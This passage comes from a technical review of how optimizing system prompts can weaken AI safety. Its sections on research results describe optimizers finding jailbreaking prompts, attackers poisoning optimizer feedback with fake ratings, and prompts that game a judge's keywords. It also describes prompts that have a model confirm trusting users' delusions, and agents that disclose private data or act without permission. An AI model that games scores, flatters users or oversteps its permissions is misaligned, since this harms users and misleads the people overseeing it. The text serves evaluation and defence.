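Nasr and colleagues say that filters remain useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks, even though determined attackers get past them. The same is plausibly true of prompts, which are cheaper and usually interfere less with ordinary tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's tasks without a defense, 75% with Spotlighting, which is prompt-based, and 39% with the Protect AI filter.

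It is uncertain how much of this carries over to current models. The adaptive results for PAT and DPP come from Vicuna, Llama-2 and Mistral, which are several generations old. Luo and Han tested 15 defenses and report that the ones they selected also work on GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They cite RPO and DPP as examples of defenses that modify the input. However, their attacks are generic and have fixed budgets, so even a good result would not show that a prompt resists a tuned attack.

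In a recent test, the guardrail that Jawad and colleagues optimized with GEPA, a reflective optimizer, let most injections through once the attacker could retry, although the prompt was for a separate filter rather than a chatbot. A developer who wants to know how well an optimized system prompt protects a current model will have to attack that model with the prompt in place.

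## How optimizing for another goal can weaken safety

A developer can make a system prompt less safe by optimizing it for another goal, even when there is no attacker. Most people who run a prompt optimizer want better answers to mathematics problems or customers' questions, and the score they optimize doesn't measure how the model handles harmful requests. Such a run could therefore weaken safety, but it is hard to find out how often this happens.

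### What the score leaves free to change

If the optimizer scores prompts only on correct answers, two equally accurate prompts get the same score, even if the model refuses nearly every harmful request with one and few with the other.

Optimizing for a task score can favor less safe prompts, because some instructions raise the score and also make the model refuse less often. Suppose a model sometimes responds to a hard question by asking for clarification, which scores zero. Adding "always give a complete answer" fixes this and raises accuracy. But the instruction also applies to a request for a scam email, because it isn't limited to legitimate questions.

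Deleting text from the prompt can also weaken safety, especially if the score penalizes length, because removing a sentence about declining dangerous requests then improves the score.

Here is an invented example with three candidates.

| Candidate | Change from the seed prompt | Accuracy | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | None | 81% | 97% |
| B | Explains the answer format | 84% | 96% |
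| C | Also says "always give a complete answer" | 86% | 71% |

An optimizer that considers only accuracy picks prompt C. If it must also keep the refusal rate on harmful requests at 95% or higher, it picks prompt B. Prompt C is two points more accurate, but out of 500 harmful requests, the model fails to refuse 145 with C and 20 with B.

If this developer measures refusals as well as accuracy, the choice between B and C isn't difficult. B scores higher than C on a weighted sum of the two whenever refusals get more than about 7% of the weight.

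Whether real prompts behave like this depends on how accuracy and refusals vary together across the candidates. If the relationship is roughly linear, a prompt whose accuracy is $z$ standard deviations above average has an expected refusal rate of

$$\mathbb E[R]=\bar R+\rho\,z\,\sigma_R,$$

where $\bar R$ is the candidates' average refusal rate, $\sigma_R$ is its standard deviation and $\rho$ is the correlation between accuracy and refusals. With $\rho=-0.4$, $\sigma_R=5$ points and $z=2$, the expected loss is 4 points. With $\rho=0$ there is no loss on average, although a single run can still end well below where it started. With a positive $\rho$, optimizing for accuracy makes the prompt safer. The correlation probably differs between tasks, and only measurement can establish it.

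Researchers disagree about how general the problem is. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats reward hacking, in which a system raises its score while bypassing the real goal, as the inevitable result of optimizing a score that compresses a richer goal. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) argues more cautiously that compression does damage only when the optimizer can reach behavior that the score misjudges, since a single number can rank answers correctly for a particular task. Wahi's view seems right because it allows for tasks on which $\rho$ is zero or positive.

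The experiments differ mainly in what the score rewarded, and that determines how much they reveal about ordinary optimization.

### When the score rewards harm

In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) ran three ordinary optimizers (GEPA, MIPROv2 and SIMBA) from DSPy, a framework for building and tuning language-model programs. Instead of a task score, the optimizers received a danger score from a judge model, GPT-5.1, which rated answers to harmful questions from 0 (safe) to 1 (actively dangerous).

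The mean danger score rose for every model with every optimizer. It went from 0.090 to as much as 0.792 on Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, and from 0.046 to as much as 0.347 on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a commercial model with extensive safety training.

Every model started with a seed prompt that included an instruction to always answer the question, so the starting scores don't measure how a normal assistant behaves. That instruction may partly explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro started at 0.645. The judge that guided the search also graded the result, and Shamsi and colleagues checked only 25 answers by hand.

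Even so, increases this large are good evidence that an ordinary optimizer can find system prompts that undo much of a model's safety training. They don't show how often optimizing for accuracy would produce such prompts by accident, because this search was designed to find them.

### When someone corrupts the feedback

A company that optimizes its prompt on customer traffic uses examples written by strangers, and its scores may come from an outside service. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested what an attacker could do by tampering with either the examples or the scores. They used the TextGrad optimizer, with GPT-4.1 as both the target model and the model that rewrote the prompt. They ran the optimizer for 50 steps on 100 harmful requests and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on 300 others.

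| What the optimizer received | ASR at the start | Highest ASR during the search |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests, scored for helpfulness | 7% | 5% |
| Harmful requests, scored for correctness | 8% | 27% |
| Harmful requests, with a harm score passed off as helpfulness | 7% | 54% |
| Fake ratings inside the requests, scored for helpfulness | 7% | 30% |
| Fake ratings inside the requests, scored for correctness | 8% | 56% |
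| Fake ratings, scored for helpfulness, with the requests marked off | 7% | 15% |

Sending harmful requests did not by itself weaken safety when the score measured helpfulness. After the first batch, the rewriting model added instructions to put safety first, although its task was only to make the answers more helpful.

Replacing the score with a measure of harm was far more effective. The rewriting model was still instructed to improve helpfulness, but it optimized for the score instead. A second optimizer, Trace, reached almost the same ASR (53%), so the weakness isn't specific to TextGrad.

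The fake ratings are more worrying because they don't require access to the score. The attacker adds text that looks like a rating to the submitted requests, and the rewriting model treats it as evidence that users valued the harmful answers. In a more realistic test, 90% of the requests came from a mostly benign set, and ASR still rose from 8% to 18%. The fake ratings may not explain the whole increase, because Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues compare this test with the run on harmful requests alone, and benign requests also give the rewriting model less reason to add safety instructions.

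All these figures use the highest ASR among the prompts the search produced. This is a sensible measure of the worst case, since a developer might stop at any step, but the prompt with the best score could be safer.

In the proposed protection, the program puts tags around each customer's request so that the rewriting model can recognize that a rating inside them is part of the request. This reduced the largest rise in ASR from 23 points to 7 without lowering the helpfulness score. However, the protection was tested against the same attack, and someone who knew about the tags could try to imitate them. Developers should therefore also strip any such tags from incoming text.

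Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues also suggest using several independent scores and investigating large disagreements between them. A falling score may be another warning sign, since the fake ratings lowered average helpfulness from 0.61 to 0.57.

Feedback can also be wrong by accident. Wahi mentions a production incident in which corrupted labels led an optimizer to remove correct compliance rules.

### When the score is flawed

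A score can also reward the wrong thing even when nobody has tampered with it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent that looked for defects in software repositories and explained its findings. A judge model graded the explanations and gave heavy weight to certain keywords. The optimizer rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those keywords. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects didn't change.

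The developers had also tuned the judge, which agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used for tuning but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. Checking a judge only on the examples used to tune it can therefore overstate its accuracy.

Other researchers gave GEPA deliberately flawed scores to see whether the optimized prompts would reveal the flaw. In one task, simulated users described delusional or speculative beliefs. The score rewarded agreement with users whose history showed they trusted AI advice uncritically, and disagreement with skeptical users.

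GEPA wrote this strategy into the system prompt in plain English. The prompt told the model to check the user's history for signs of trust or skepticism, then confirm or debunk the belief accordingly. When the researchers instead trained a model's weights on the same score, its written reasoning very rarely mentioned that it treated the two kinds of user differently.

Because the strategy was in the prompt, the researchers could remove it by having a language model delete the instructions that exploited the score and leave the rest. With the edited prompt, the model stopped agreeing with the trusting users' delusions. Across the three tasks in the study, deletion generally lowered the flawed score and raised a measure of what the researchers wanted.

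Even after the main instruction was deleted, some prompts still contained a list of technical-sounding words that led the model to support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. An edited prompt therefore needs to be tested again, even if it looks clean. A prompt may also not mention an exploit that the model already used before the search, because no added instruction was needed to produce it.

This kind of review works well when the score rewards the bad behavior, because the rewriting model then has to describe the behavior to get more of it. It works less well when lost refusals are only a side effect, because an instruction like "Always give a complete answer" doesn't mention harm, and a deleted safety instruction doesn't appear in the new prompt at all. Reviewers should at least compare the new prompt with the seed prompt line by line to see what was removed.

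Limiting the size of the edits isn't reliable either. Wahi points out that one line can change behavior a lot while a long addition changes little. A limit on behavior gives a real guarantee, but it is hard to meet. An inequality that Wahi uses for scoring errors gives, when applied to refusals,

$$|R_{\text{new}}-R_{\text{old}}|\le\sqrt{d/2}.$$

Here $R$ is the refusal rate on harmful requests, and $d$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence on those requests, which measures how far the new prompt shifts the probabilities of the model's possible answers. To guarantee that $R$ changes by at most 5 percentage points, $d$ must be no more than 0.005, and a change of tone alone would probably exceed that. A developer who measured the divergence only on mathematics problems would have no guarantee about harmful requests. Counting refusals directly is easier than using $d$ to limit the possible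 change in $R$.

### When the score rewards only ordinary work

Most developers have a genuine task, an untampered score and no attacker. The best evidence in this setting comes from agents that learn from experience, not from prompt optimizers. These agents record lessons as text, which, like an optimized prompt, changes the model's behavior without changing its weights, so the comparison is useful though imperfect.

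Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a coding agent work through ordinary software problems for three rounds and write down strategies from its attempts. They then asked it for malicious code. Adding the strategies to the agent's context lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised ASR from 0.6% to 20.6%. More than half of the lost refusals didn't turn into successful attacks, so both rates are worth reporting.

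Telling the agent to treat the strategies as references and make its own decision raised refusals back to 66.9% and lowered ASR to 13.1%. This is a useful improvement for one added instruction, but it is far from a full recovery.

Shao and colleagues also used a program called AFlow to optimize an agent's workflow, the sequence of steps it runs, on ordinary programming problems. Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and ASR rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. This looks like dramatic evidence that optimizing for accuracy destroys safety, but there is a simpler explanation. The optimized workflow generates three solutions independently and selects one. If each attempt refuses 36.3% of the time and the selection step always prefers a solution to a refusal, the whole workflow refuses only when all three attempts do:

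$$0.363^3\approx 4.8\%.$$

That is close to the measured 5.6%. Repetition alone could explain nearly the whole drop, with no change in how likely the model is to help on a single attempt. The result is a good reason for caution with workflows that generate several answers, but it is weak evidence about the effect of prompt wording.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They had agents collect experience only from benign tasks, then gave them harmful ones. ASR rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks. It rose by 6 to 14 points on BrowserART, which tests web-browsing agents, and by 3 to 12 points on SafeAgentBench, which tests simulated household robots.

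They also tested whether the longer context was the cause by replacing the experience with descriptive detail of matching length in the system instructions. Each cell shows the attack success rate (ASR) before the agent gathered experience, with the experience, and with the added detail instead.

| Model | BrowserART | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 37% / 51% / 38% | 21.2% / 27.9% / 23.4% |
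| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% / 22% / 17% | 30.1% / 36.8% / 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% / 64% / 49% | 24.5% / 32.3% / 24.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% / 51% / 41% | 25.3% / 27.9% / 22.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% / 79% / 68% | 15.6% / 24.5% / 16.0% |

The added instructions barely changed the attack success rate (ASR), so the content of the experience caused most of the increase. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to a bias toward action, because records of completed tasks show how to proceed but almost never when to stop. In a test with GPT-4o, giving the agent more of these records at once made it less safe, even though each record was harmless.

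However, part of the increase comes from the agent becoming more competent. The researchers examined cases in which the experience turned a safe outcome into an unsafe one. On SafeAgentBench, the main cause in 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, was that the experience had corrected the agent's output format, which let the agent finish a harmful task it would previously have failed at. This makes the agent more dangerous, but in these cases it was already attempting the task, so it isn't refusing less, and the experience wouldn't have weakened any safety instruction.

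Adding records of refused harmful tasks kept the attack success rate down, but the agents completed fewer benign tasks, apparently because they refused too often. Giving an optimizer examples of refusals could cause the same problem unless the score also covers harmless requests.

### Agents that rewrite their own system prompt

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to prompt optimization. It tested personal-assistant agents that could rewrite one part of their own setup after feedback on completed tasks. In a third of the experiments, that part was the files that make up the system prompt. The agents never received a safety score. Das and colleagues then froze each agent and gave it new tasks on which it might, for example, disclose private information or act without permission.

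The agents that had rewritten themselves completed 47.2% of the new tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged agents. But they also failed the safety check in 316 of 720 tests (43.9%), while the unchanged agents never failed. When only the system prompt could change, the failure rate was 38.75%. In many of these cases, a new rule containing words such as "always" or "default" took priority over the safety text at the top of the prompt, much as in the invented example.

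The contrast between 43.9% and zero is misleading, though, because Das and colleagues searched for tasks on which the rewritten agent failed and the unchanged one didn't, trying up to six versions of each task. If two identical agents each failed at random 24% of the time, there would be about an 18% chance on any given version that the first failed and the second didn't. A search through six versions would find at least one such case about 70% of the time. A judge also had to trace each failure to an earlier rewrite, which rules out some coincidences. Even so, neither 43.9% nor zero is an estimate of how often agents fail in normal use.

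In a fairer comparison that counts every version tried, the rewritten agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged agents in 833 (24%). This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the true gap is probably smaller because the search revised the tasks to catch the rewritten agents failing. The study shows that useful rewrites can cause safety failures, though Das and colleagues say their cases may not be representative.

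### Tests of prompt optimizers

There is little direct evidence about prompt optimizers. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues ran a real optimizer with an honest correctness score, and the attack success rate rose from 8% to 27%. But all the training requests were harmful, so the score rewarded correct answers to harmful requests, which few ordinary tasks would do. When they used a helpfulness score on the same requests, the prompt became slightly safer. They suspect that this score partly reflects harmlessness.

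*Does DSPy prompt optimization weaken adversarial robustness?* (Imran Ahamed, 2026) examines whether optimizing a prompt for another goal makes an agent more vulnerable to prompt injection, rather than to jailbreaks. Ahamed found no direct published measurement of this, so he built a small benchmark from AgentDojo's simulated workplace. He optimized an agent's prompt on ordinary questions about emails and calendars, then attacked the agent.

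Before optimization, the agent resisted the harder of two attacks 80% of the time. Ahamed first reported that the optimizer BootstrapFewShot did better than MIPROv2 and GEPA. He withdrew this ranking after repeating the experiment with two more random seeds. BootstrapFewShot then came last at 60%, and the other two were at 73%.

All three averages are still below 80%, but each test used only five tasks. Over three seeds, the difference between 80% and 73% is one run in 15. The starting agent also completed none of its ordinary tasks, so it may have resisted attacks partly because it could do very little. Ahamed rightly calls the result a hypothesis to test on a larger scale.

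On a narrow task, a prompt can remain safe even when it is optimized only for accuracy, as PromptBreeder's animal-classification prompt did in the tests by Sinha and colleagues.

There is good evidence that written records of successful work can make agents less safe, at least when they explain how to act but not when to refuse. It is reasonable to expect the same from some optimized prompts, particularly those for open-ended assistants. The size of the effect when GEPA or MIPROv2 optimizes a prompt for an ordinary task is unknown, and it could be close to zero for many tasks.

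### An experiment that would settle the matter

A convincing experiment would optimize prompts for ordinary tasks, keep all safety tests hidden from the optimizer, and compare the results with several controls.

| Prompt | How the researchers make it | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Leave it unchanged | The starting level of safety |
| Optimized | Accept rewrites that raise accuracy | The total change |
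| Randomly accepted | Use the same rewriting model, but accept rewrites at random | The effect of selecting for accuracy |
| Lengthened | Add neutral text to the seed until it is as long as the optimized prompt | The effect of length |
| Protected | Optimize for accuracy, but don't let the program edit the safety instructions | The effect of deleting or rewording those instructions |

The prompt made by accepting rewrites at random is a control, because the rewriting model may tend to add phrases such as "be thorough and complete" regardless of how they affect the score. If refusals fall as much with random acceptance as with optimization, the rewriting model is causing the drop, and a better scoring method might not help.

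The lengthened prompt is a necessary control because length alone can affect refusals. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding to agents' contexts, and at the same length some models refused more while others refused less. Few optimized prompts are that long, so the effect may be small here, but the control takes little extra work.

The tasks should include a narrow one, such as classifying reviews, and an open-ended one, such as answering customers' questions. The researchers should test several current models, because most of these studies used older models, which may lose more or less safety than models with stronger safety training.

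To test whether optimizing for another goal weakens safety, researchers would measure how often the model refuses plain harmful requests, gives harmful answers to jailbroken ones, and wrongly refuses borderline requests under each prompt. They would grade refusal separately from the quality of any harmful help, so that they don't mistake a more competent model for a more willing one. They would also run an adaptive attack with the same budget against the seed and optimized prompts, since a model can keep refusing plain harmful requests under an optimized prompt and still become easier to jailbreak.

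A study of this effect needs several optimized prompts per task, because each run of the optimizer can produce a different prompt. If the final refusal rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, 20 runs estimate the average to within about 2 points. The study should also report the spread. An average loss of 1 point could mean that every prompt became slightly weaker, or that 19 were unaffected and one lost 20 points, and a developer who runs the optimizer once needs to know which.

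If refusals fell more with the optimized prompts than with the randomly accepted and lengthened ones, across several tasks and models, selection for accuracy would be the cause. If the protected prompts avoided this loss, developers could prevent most of it by preventing the optimizer from editing safety instructions. If the protected prompts didn't avoid it, the loss would come from instructions the optimizer had added, and developers would have to include refusals in the score or require a minimum refusal rate.

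## Deciding whether an optimized prompt is fit to release

Until someone runs that experiment, a developer can't tell from published results whether a particular optimized prompt is safe, and has to test it against the prompt already in use.

### Freeze the old prompt

The developer first saves the current system prompt as a baseline, along with everything else that affects the result: the exact model version, decoding settings, tools, and the judge model with its grading instructions. If any of these other factors differ between the tests of the baseline and the optimized prompt, the developer can't attribute a change in results to the prompt alone.

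Developers should also set limits before they see the results, for example that the share of harmful requests answered may rise by at most one percentage point. A developer who sets the limit afterward can easily find a reason to accept the results.

### Test both prompts on requests the optimizer never saw

An optimizer keeps the candidate with the highest score, and part of that score is luck. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* gives a rough estimate of how much. If none of $k$ candidates is really better than the seed prompt, the best of them will still appear better by about

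$$\frac{\sigma_\Delta}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{2\ln k},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\sigma_\Delta$ is the standard deviation, across examples, of the difference between a candidate's score and the seed's.

Suppose an optimizer tries 20 candidates on 50 harmful requests, and each candidate changes the verdict on 10% of them. Then $\sigma_\Delta$ is about 0.32, and the formula predicts that the winner will look about 11 points safer by luck alone. Simulations in the same paper gave typical values 25% to 44% lower, so the formula tends to overestimate, but even a 6-point gain from luck could hide a real loss of safety.

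*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* tested SkillOpt, an optimizer that edits a file of advice placed in the model's context, on question answering with Qwen3.8-27B. The score on the selection examples rose from 62.0 to 77.6, but the score on 500 unseen questions fell by 3.2 points. GEPA's gain on mathematics did carry over to unseen problems, where it was 7.6 points. These scores measure task performance, but selection works the same way when the score measures refusals.

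The unseen set can include the same safety tests as the proposed experiment, including the adaptive attack, and ordinary tasks. If the developer reads the failures and optimizes the prompt again, the set has become training data, and the developer needs a new unseen set for the final decision.

### What zero failures can show

If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance is 5%:

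$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of 100 jailbreak attempts succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 3%. If none of 1,000 succeeds, the bound is about 0.3%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 attempts with no successes.

The bound gets much weaker when the developer looks at categories of harm separately. If 400 harmful requests are split equally among 20 categories, each category has only 20, and no successful attacks in 20 attempts leaves an upper bound of 14% on the attack success rate. The most dangerous categories therefore need far more than an equal share of the tests.

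Repeating each of 100 requests ten times doesn't give 1,000 independent attempts, because some requests get through much more easily than others. The bound also covers only attacks like those in the sample, so a thousand failed role-play jailbreaks provide no bound on the success rate of a gradient search.

### Compare the prompts request by request

Suppose a developer sends the same 400 harmful requests to the model with each prompt and gets these results.

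| | Refused with the new prompt | Answered with the new prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refused with the old prompt | 368 | 12 |
| Answered with the old prompt | 3 | 17 |

The model answers 20 harmful requests with the old prompt and 29 with the new one, a net loss of 9 refusals, or 2.25 percentage points.

Only the 15 requests on which the outcome changed show which prompt is safer. If the prompts were equally safe, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3:

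$$p=2\sum_{i=0}^{3}\binom{15}{i}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{15}=\frac{2\times 576}{32{,}768}\approx 0.035.$$

Such a split would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence that the new prompt is less safe. A test that assumed the results came from two separate sets of requests would give a $p$ of about 0.18, which might lead the developer to dismiss the loss as noise.

A high $p$ doesn't show that a prompt is safe, though. If 5 requests had changed for the worse and 1 for the better, $p$ would be 0.22, but the approximate 95% interval would extend to a loss of 2.2 points. In the example above, the interval runs from 0.4 to 4.1 points. The developer should compare the upper end of the interval with the limit set in advance, and collect more requests if it exceeds that limit.

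Some changes will come from randomness in the model's answers. Running the old prompt twice shows how many verdicts change when nothing else does.

It also helps to read the answers that changed. In a mathematics test with DeepSeek V4 Flash, *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* found that GEPA's prompt turned 18 wrong answers into correct ones and 4 correct answers into wrong ones. In 12 of the 18, the model had previously run out of space before giving a final answer. In the other six, only the format had been wrong, so none of the 18 showed better mathematical reasoning. Responses newly counted as answering harmful requests may likewise range from usable instructions to vague remarks that a judge failed to count as refusals.

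### Repeat the optimization with several random seeds

An optimizer makes random choices, such as which examples to show the rewriting model. A random seed (unrelated to the seed prompt) is a number that fixes these choices. Running the optimizer with several random seeds shows how much the result depends on chance.

In the SkillOpt test, a second run of the whole process on Qwen3.8-27B produced different versions of three of the four optimized texts. SkillOpt's text lowered the question-answering score by 0.3 points in one run and 3.2 in the other. The score without the text was the same in both runs, so the difference between the texts probably explains most of the gap.

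Several good runs don't guarantee that the next one will be good. If five runs all produce acceptable prompts, the 95% upper bound on the share of bad runs is still 45%, by the same formula as before. So the developer has to test the exact prompt to be released, not just the optimizer that produced it.

Choosing the best of five prompts by their scores on the final test set would again favor prompts that scored well by luck. It is better to choose the winner on the selection examples and run only that prompt on the final test set. If one run in five deletes a safety instruction, the developer should also fix the scoring method or protect that instruction, because the next run could delete it too.

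### Check the grades with a second judge and people

A second judge from another model family should grade the same answers. A person should then read every answer the judges disagree on and every pair whose verdict changed between prompts (15 pairs in the example). This person should not know which prompt produced which answer.

Reviewers also need to read a random sample of the answers that both judges called safe, since both can make the same mistake. If a reviewer reads 100 of these and finds nothing harmful, up to about 3% of all such answers could still be harmful.

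Comparing two prompts doesn't cancel out a judge's errors, because the new prompt may look safer to the judge only because it makes the model open more answers with an apology.

### Read every changed instruction

Next, someone compares the prompts line by line and asks which requests each new instruction applies to and what each deleted one prevented.

Optimizers sometimes copy details from their training examples. SkillOpt's mathematics advice for DeepSeek included an identity about regular octahedrons that apparently came from one training problem. The equivalent in a safety prompt would be a rule about one specific harmful request, which would lengthen the prompt but protect against little else.

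Reading an optimized prompt can't replace testing it, because a harmful instruction may look sensible. SkillOpt produced an instruction for DeepSeek to include attached details in its answers, such as "8,211 at the 2010 census" instead of "8,211". Few reviewers would object to that, but DeepSeek's score on unseen questions fell by 6.2 points with the text that contained this instruction.

### Release in stages, with a way back

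A developer can first use the new prompt for 1% of traffic, then 10%, then all of it. In the invented service with 100,000 requests a day, 500 of them harmful, the 1% stage covers about 995 harmless requests and 5 harmful ones a day.

If over-refusal rose from 1% to 4%, wrongful refusals in this group would increase from about 10 a day to about 40, which the developer would notice quickly. But a 2.25-point drop in the refusal rate for harmful requests would add only about one harmful answer every nine days. A small first stage is therefore good for finding over-refusal and broken answer formats, but the developer has to test before release whether the model gives more harmful help.

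Each account should stay with one prompt during this period. Otherwise, an attacker who gets a refusal can try again and may reach the weaker prompt.

The developer should decide in advance when to restore the old prompt, for example after one confirmed answer with dangerous instructions. Restoring it should take a single change, so the developer needs to store both versions with their settings. OpenAI plans to end its hosted prompt objects on November 30, 2026, and tells developers to move prompts into their application code, where version control can keep both versions. However, the developer can return to the tested setup only while the provider still offers the model that the old prompt was tested on.

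### What should trigger a new test

A new target model is the clearest reason to test again, because an optimized prompt may not work as well on it. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested 11 models on language inference with each other's optimized system prompts and reports that accuracy fell by 1.4% on average. About 90% of individual answers were the same as with the model's original prompt. If refusals behaved similarly, nearly 40 of 400 verdicts could change while the average hardly moved.

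Other studies found better transfer between models. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), accuracy rose in 31 of 49 transfers and fell in 16. But the prompt with the largest gain on its own model lowered accuracy on five of the seven other models, so a prompt that does well on the old model should still be tested on the new one. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) found that prompts for questions about images, transferred from other models, beat one that TextGrad had optimized directly on the new model. The transferred prompts averaged between 71.5 and 73.1, while a prompt optimized on the new model with the paper's own method averaged 75.0.

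Optimizing a prompt again after moving it to another model can also make it worse. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) describes prompts that kept gains of 1.3% to 3.3% when moved from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. Further optimization on GPT-4o often reduced those gains by overwriting useful instructions. Soft prompts depend even more on the original model. On vision tasks, *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) found that trained vectors lost most, but not all, of their value on another model version.

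All these studies measured task performance, not refusals, but safety prompts can transfer badly too, as the AEGIS detection prompt did.

A newer model can also be safer overall but worse in particular ways. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, but it was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts and refused more legitimate requests in cyber-related coding tests.

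Developers who use hosted models will face this test regularly. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model and recommends running representative requests on both the old and new models before switching. It has scheduled the API shutdown of GPT-5 for December 11, 2026.

An optimized prompt needs another test when the model gets new tools, because they give the model new ways to cause harm and attackers new places to hide instructions. The effect of optimization can also depend on the surrounding system. *MAS-PromptBench* (Bai and Shi, 2026) adapted GEPA to teams of agents. The optimized prompts raised performance by up to 24 points or lowered it by up to 16, depending on the task and how the agents were connected.

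A longer prompt needs testing even if its safety instructions haven't changed, because models follow each rule less reliably as the number of rules grows. When only the judge changes, the developer can usually have the new judge grade saved answers from both prompts. Comparing the old judge's grades for one prompt with the new judge's grades for the other would make a stricter judge look like a less safe prompt.

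### Safety features of commercial optimizers

Google's optimizer has a built-in safety score. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation doesn't describe one, and none of the three companies describes a minimum level of safety that a prompt must meet.

Google Cloud's *Data-driven prompt optimizer* rewrites system instructions and scores the new versions on examples the developer supplies. Its "safety" metric grades whether a response contains unsafe text. The developer can combine up to three metrics in a weighted sum, but a gain in quality can then outweigh a loss of safety. The safety metric also doesn't penalize over-refusal, because a refusal contains no unsafe text.

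A custom metric can give an unsafe answer a score of zero. But Google's example function receives a single response and its reference answer, so it can't enforce a limit on the failure rate across all examples. The developer has to check that limit separately.

Supplying the safety rules as the value of a placeholder may help protect them, because Google says the optimizer doesn't change that text. The developer would still need to check that the placeholder remains in the final prompt and that no new instruction contradicts the rules.

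OpenAI's *Prompt optimizer* revises a prompt using the developer's ratings, written criticism and graders. It therefore optimizes for safety only if the developer supplies examples and grades that cover safety. OpenAI warns that an optimized prompt can do worse on some inputs and tells developers to evaluate and review it before use. OpenAI plans to shut down the version that works from datasets on November 30, 2026, along with the rest of its evaluation platform.

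According to Anthropic, its prompt improver finds the examples in a prompt, drafts a clearer structure, adds reasoning instructions and then updates the examples. Developers test the result with a separate evaluation tool. Because the improver doesn't search for a high score, it can't exploit a flawed one, but it can still change a safety instruction. Its output therefore needs the same test before release as a prompt optimized for a score.

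### System prompt changes in system cards

System cards, the reports that companies publish about a model's abilities and safety, contain some evidence that system prompts help models handle harmful requests. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the model handled these requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt, in both single messages and longer conversations. This compares a whole system prompt with none, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the safety instructions.

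Figures for political questions show how much such an effect can vary between models. The claude.ai system prompt instructs the model to engage even-handedly with different viewpoints, and Anthropic measured how often its models acknowledged other points of view.

| Model | API | claude.ai | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45.7% | 52.9% | 7.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41.4% | 60.2% | 18.8 points |

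Sonnet 5.5 did worse than its predecessor through the API but better on claude.ai. Testing the model without the application's system prompt would have given the wrong ranking for claude.ai users. The claude.ai prompt may have changed between the two tests, so the improvement there may not be due entirely to the model.

More precise wording can also fix a specific failure. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5* quotes Anthropic's 2025 system card on a customer-service test in which the policy banned certain modifications, but the model found indirect ways to make them. The model stopped doing this when the policy explicitly ruled out every path to a modification. An optimizer could fix this kind of failure because the cause was a gap in the instructions.

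These results support using safety instructions, but they aren't evidence that automatic optimization writes better ones.

### When another remedy is better

A hard limit on what the model can do is better than a prompt when the developer can state the rule exactly. If a customer service agent must never refund more than $100, the payment system should reject larger refunds. An instruction in the prompt would work only as often as the model followed it, whereas a correctly written check in the payment system works whatever the model outputs. Developers can limit file access and permission to send email in the same way. These limits are especially useful against prompt injection because a hidden instruction can't make an agent use access it doesn't have.

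A classifier is the better remedy for severe harm that can be recognized from the text of a request or answer. For weapons covered by its lower chemical and biological risk threshold, Anthropic lists real-time classifiers, access controls, a bug bounty, threat monitoring, rapid responses to jailbreaks and protection against theft of the model's weights. The system prompt isn't on the list. That makes sense, because even if 1,000 test attacks all failed, the true success rate could still be 0.3%, which is too high for help with a weapon that could kill thousands.

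Classifiers also block legitimate requests. Anthropic reroutes queries on some risky topics from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 5. These safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, but they are sometimes triggered by harmless requests. Adaptive attackers have bypassed most of the filters they were tested against, so a classifier is best used as an additional defense.

A model needs safety training if it keeps answering plainly harmful requests under several well-written prompts, or if it follows the user when the user contradicts the system prompt. More prompt optimization is unlikely to fix a model that hasn't learned which instructions take priority. Developers who use open-weight models can train them further, but many others will have to switch to a better-trained model. On January 6, 2027, for example, OpenAI will stop letting its remaining self-serve customers start new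 fine-tuning jobs.

An optimized prompt is most useful for rules that depend on the application and require judgment, such as how much medical detail to give nurses or where to send a user in distress. The developer can change these rules quickly, and an occasional mistake is usually tolerable.
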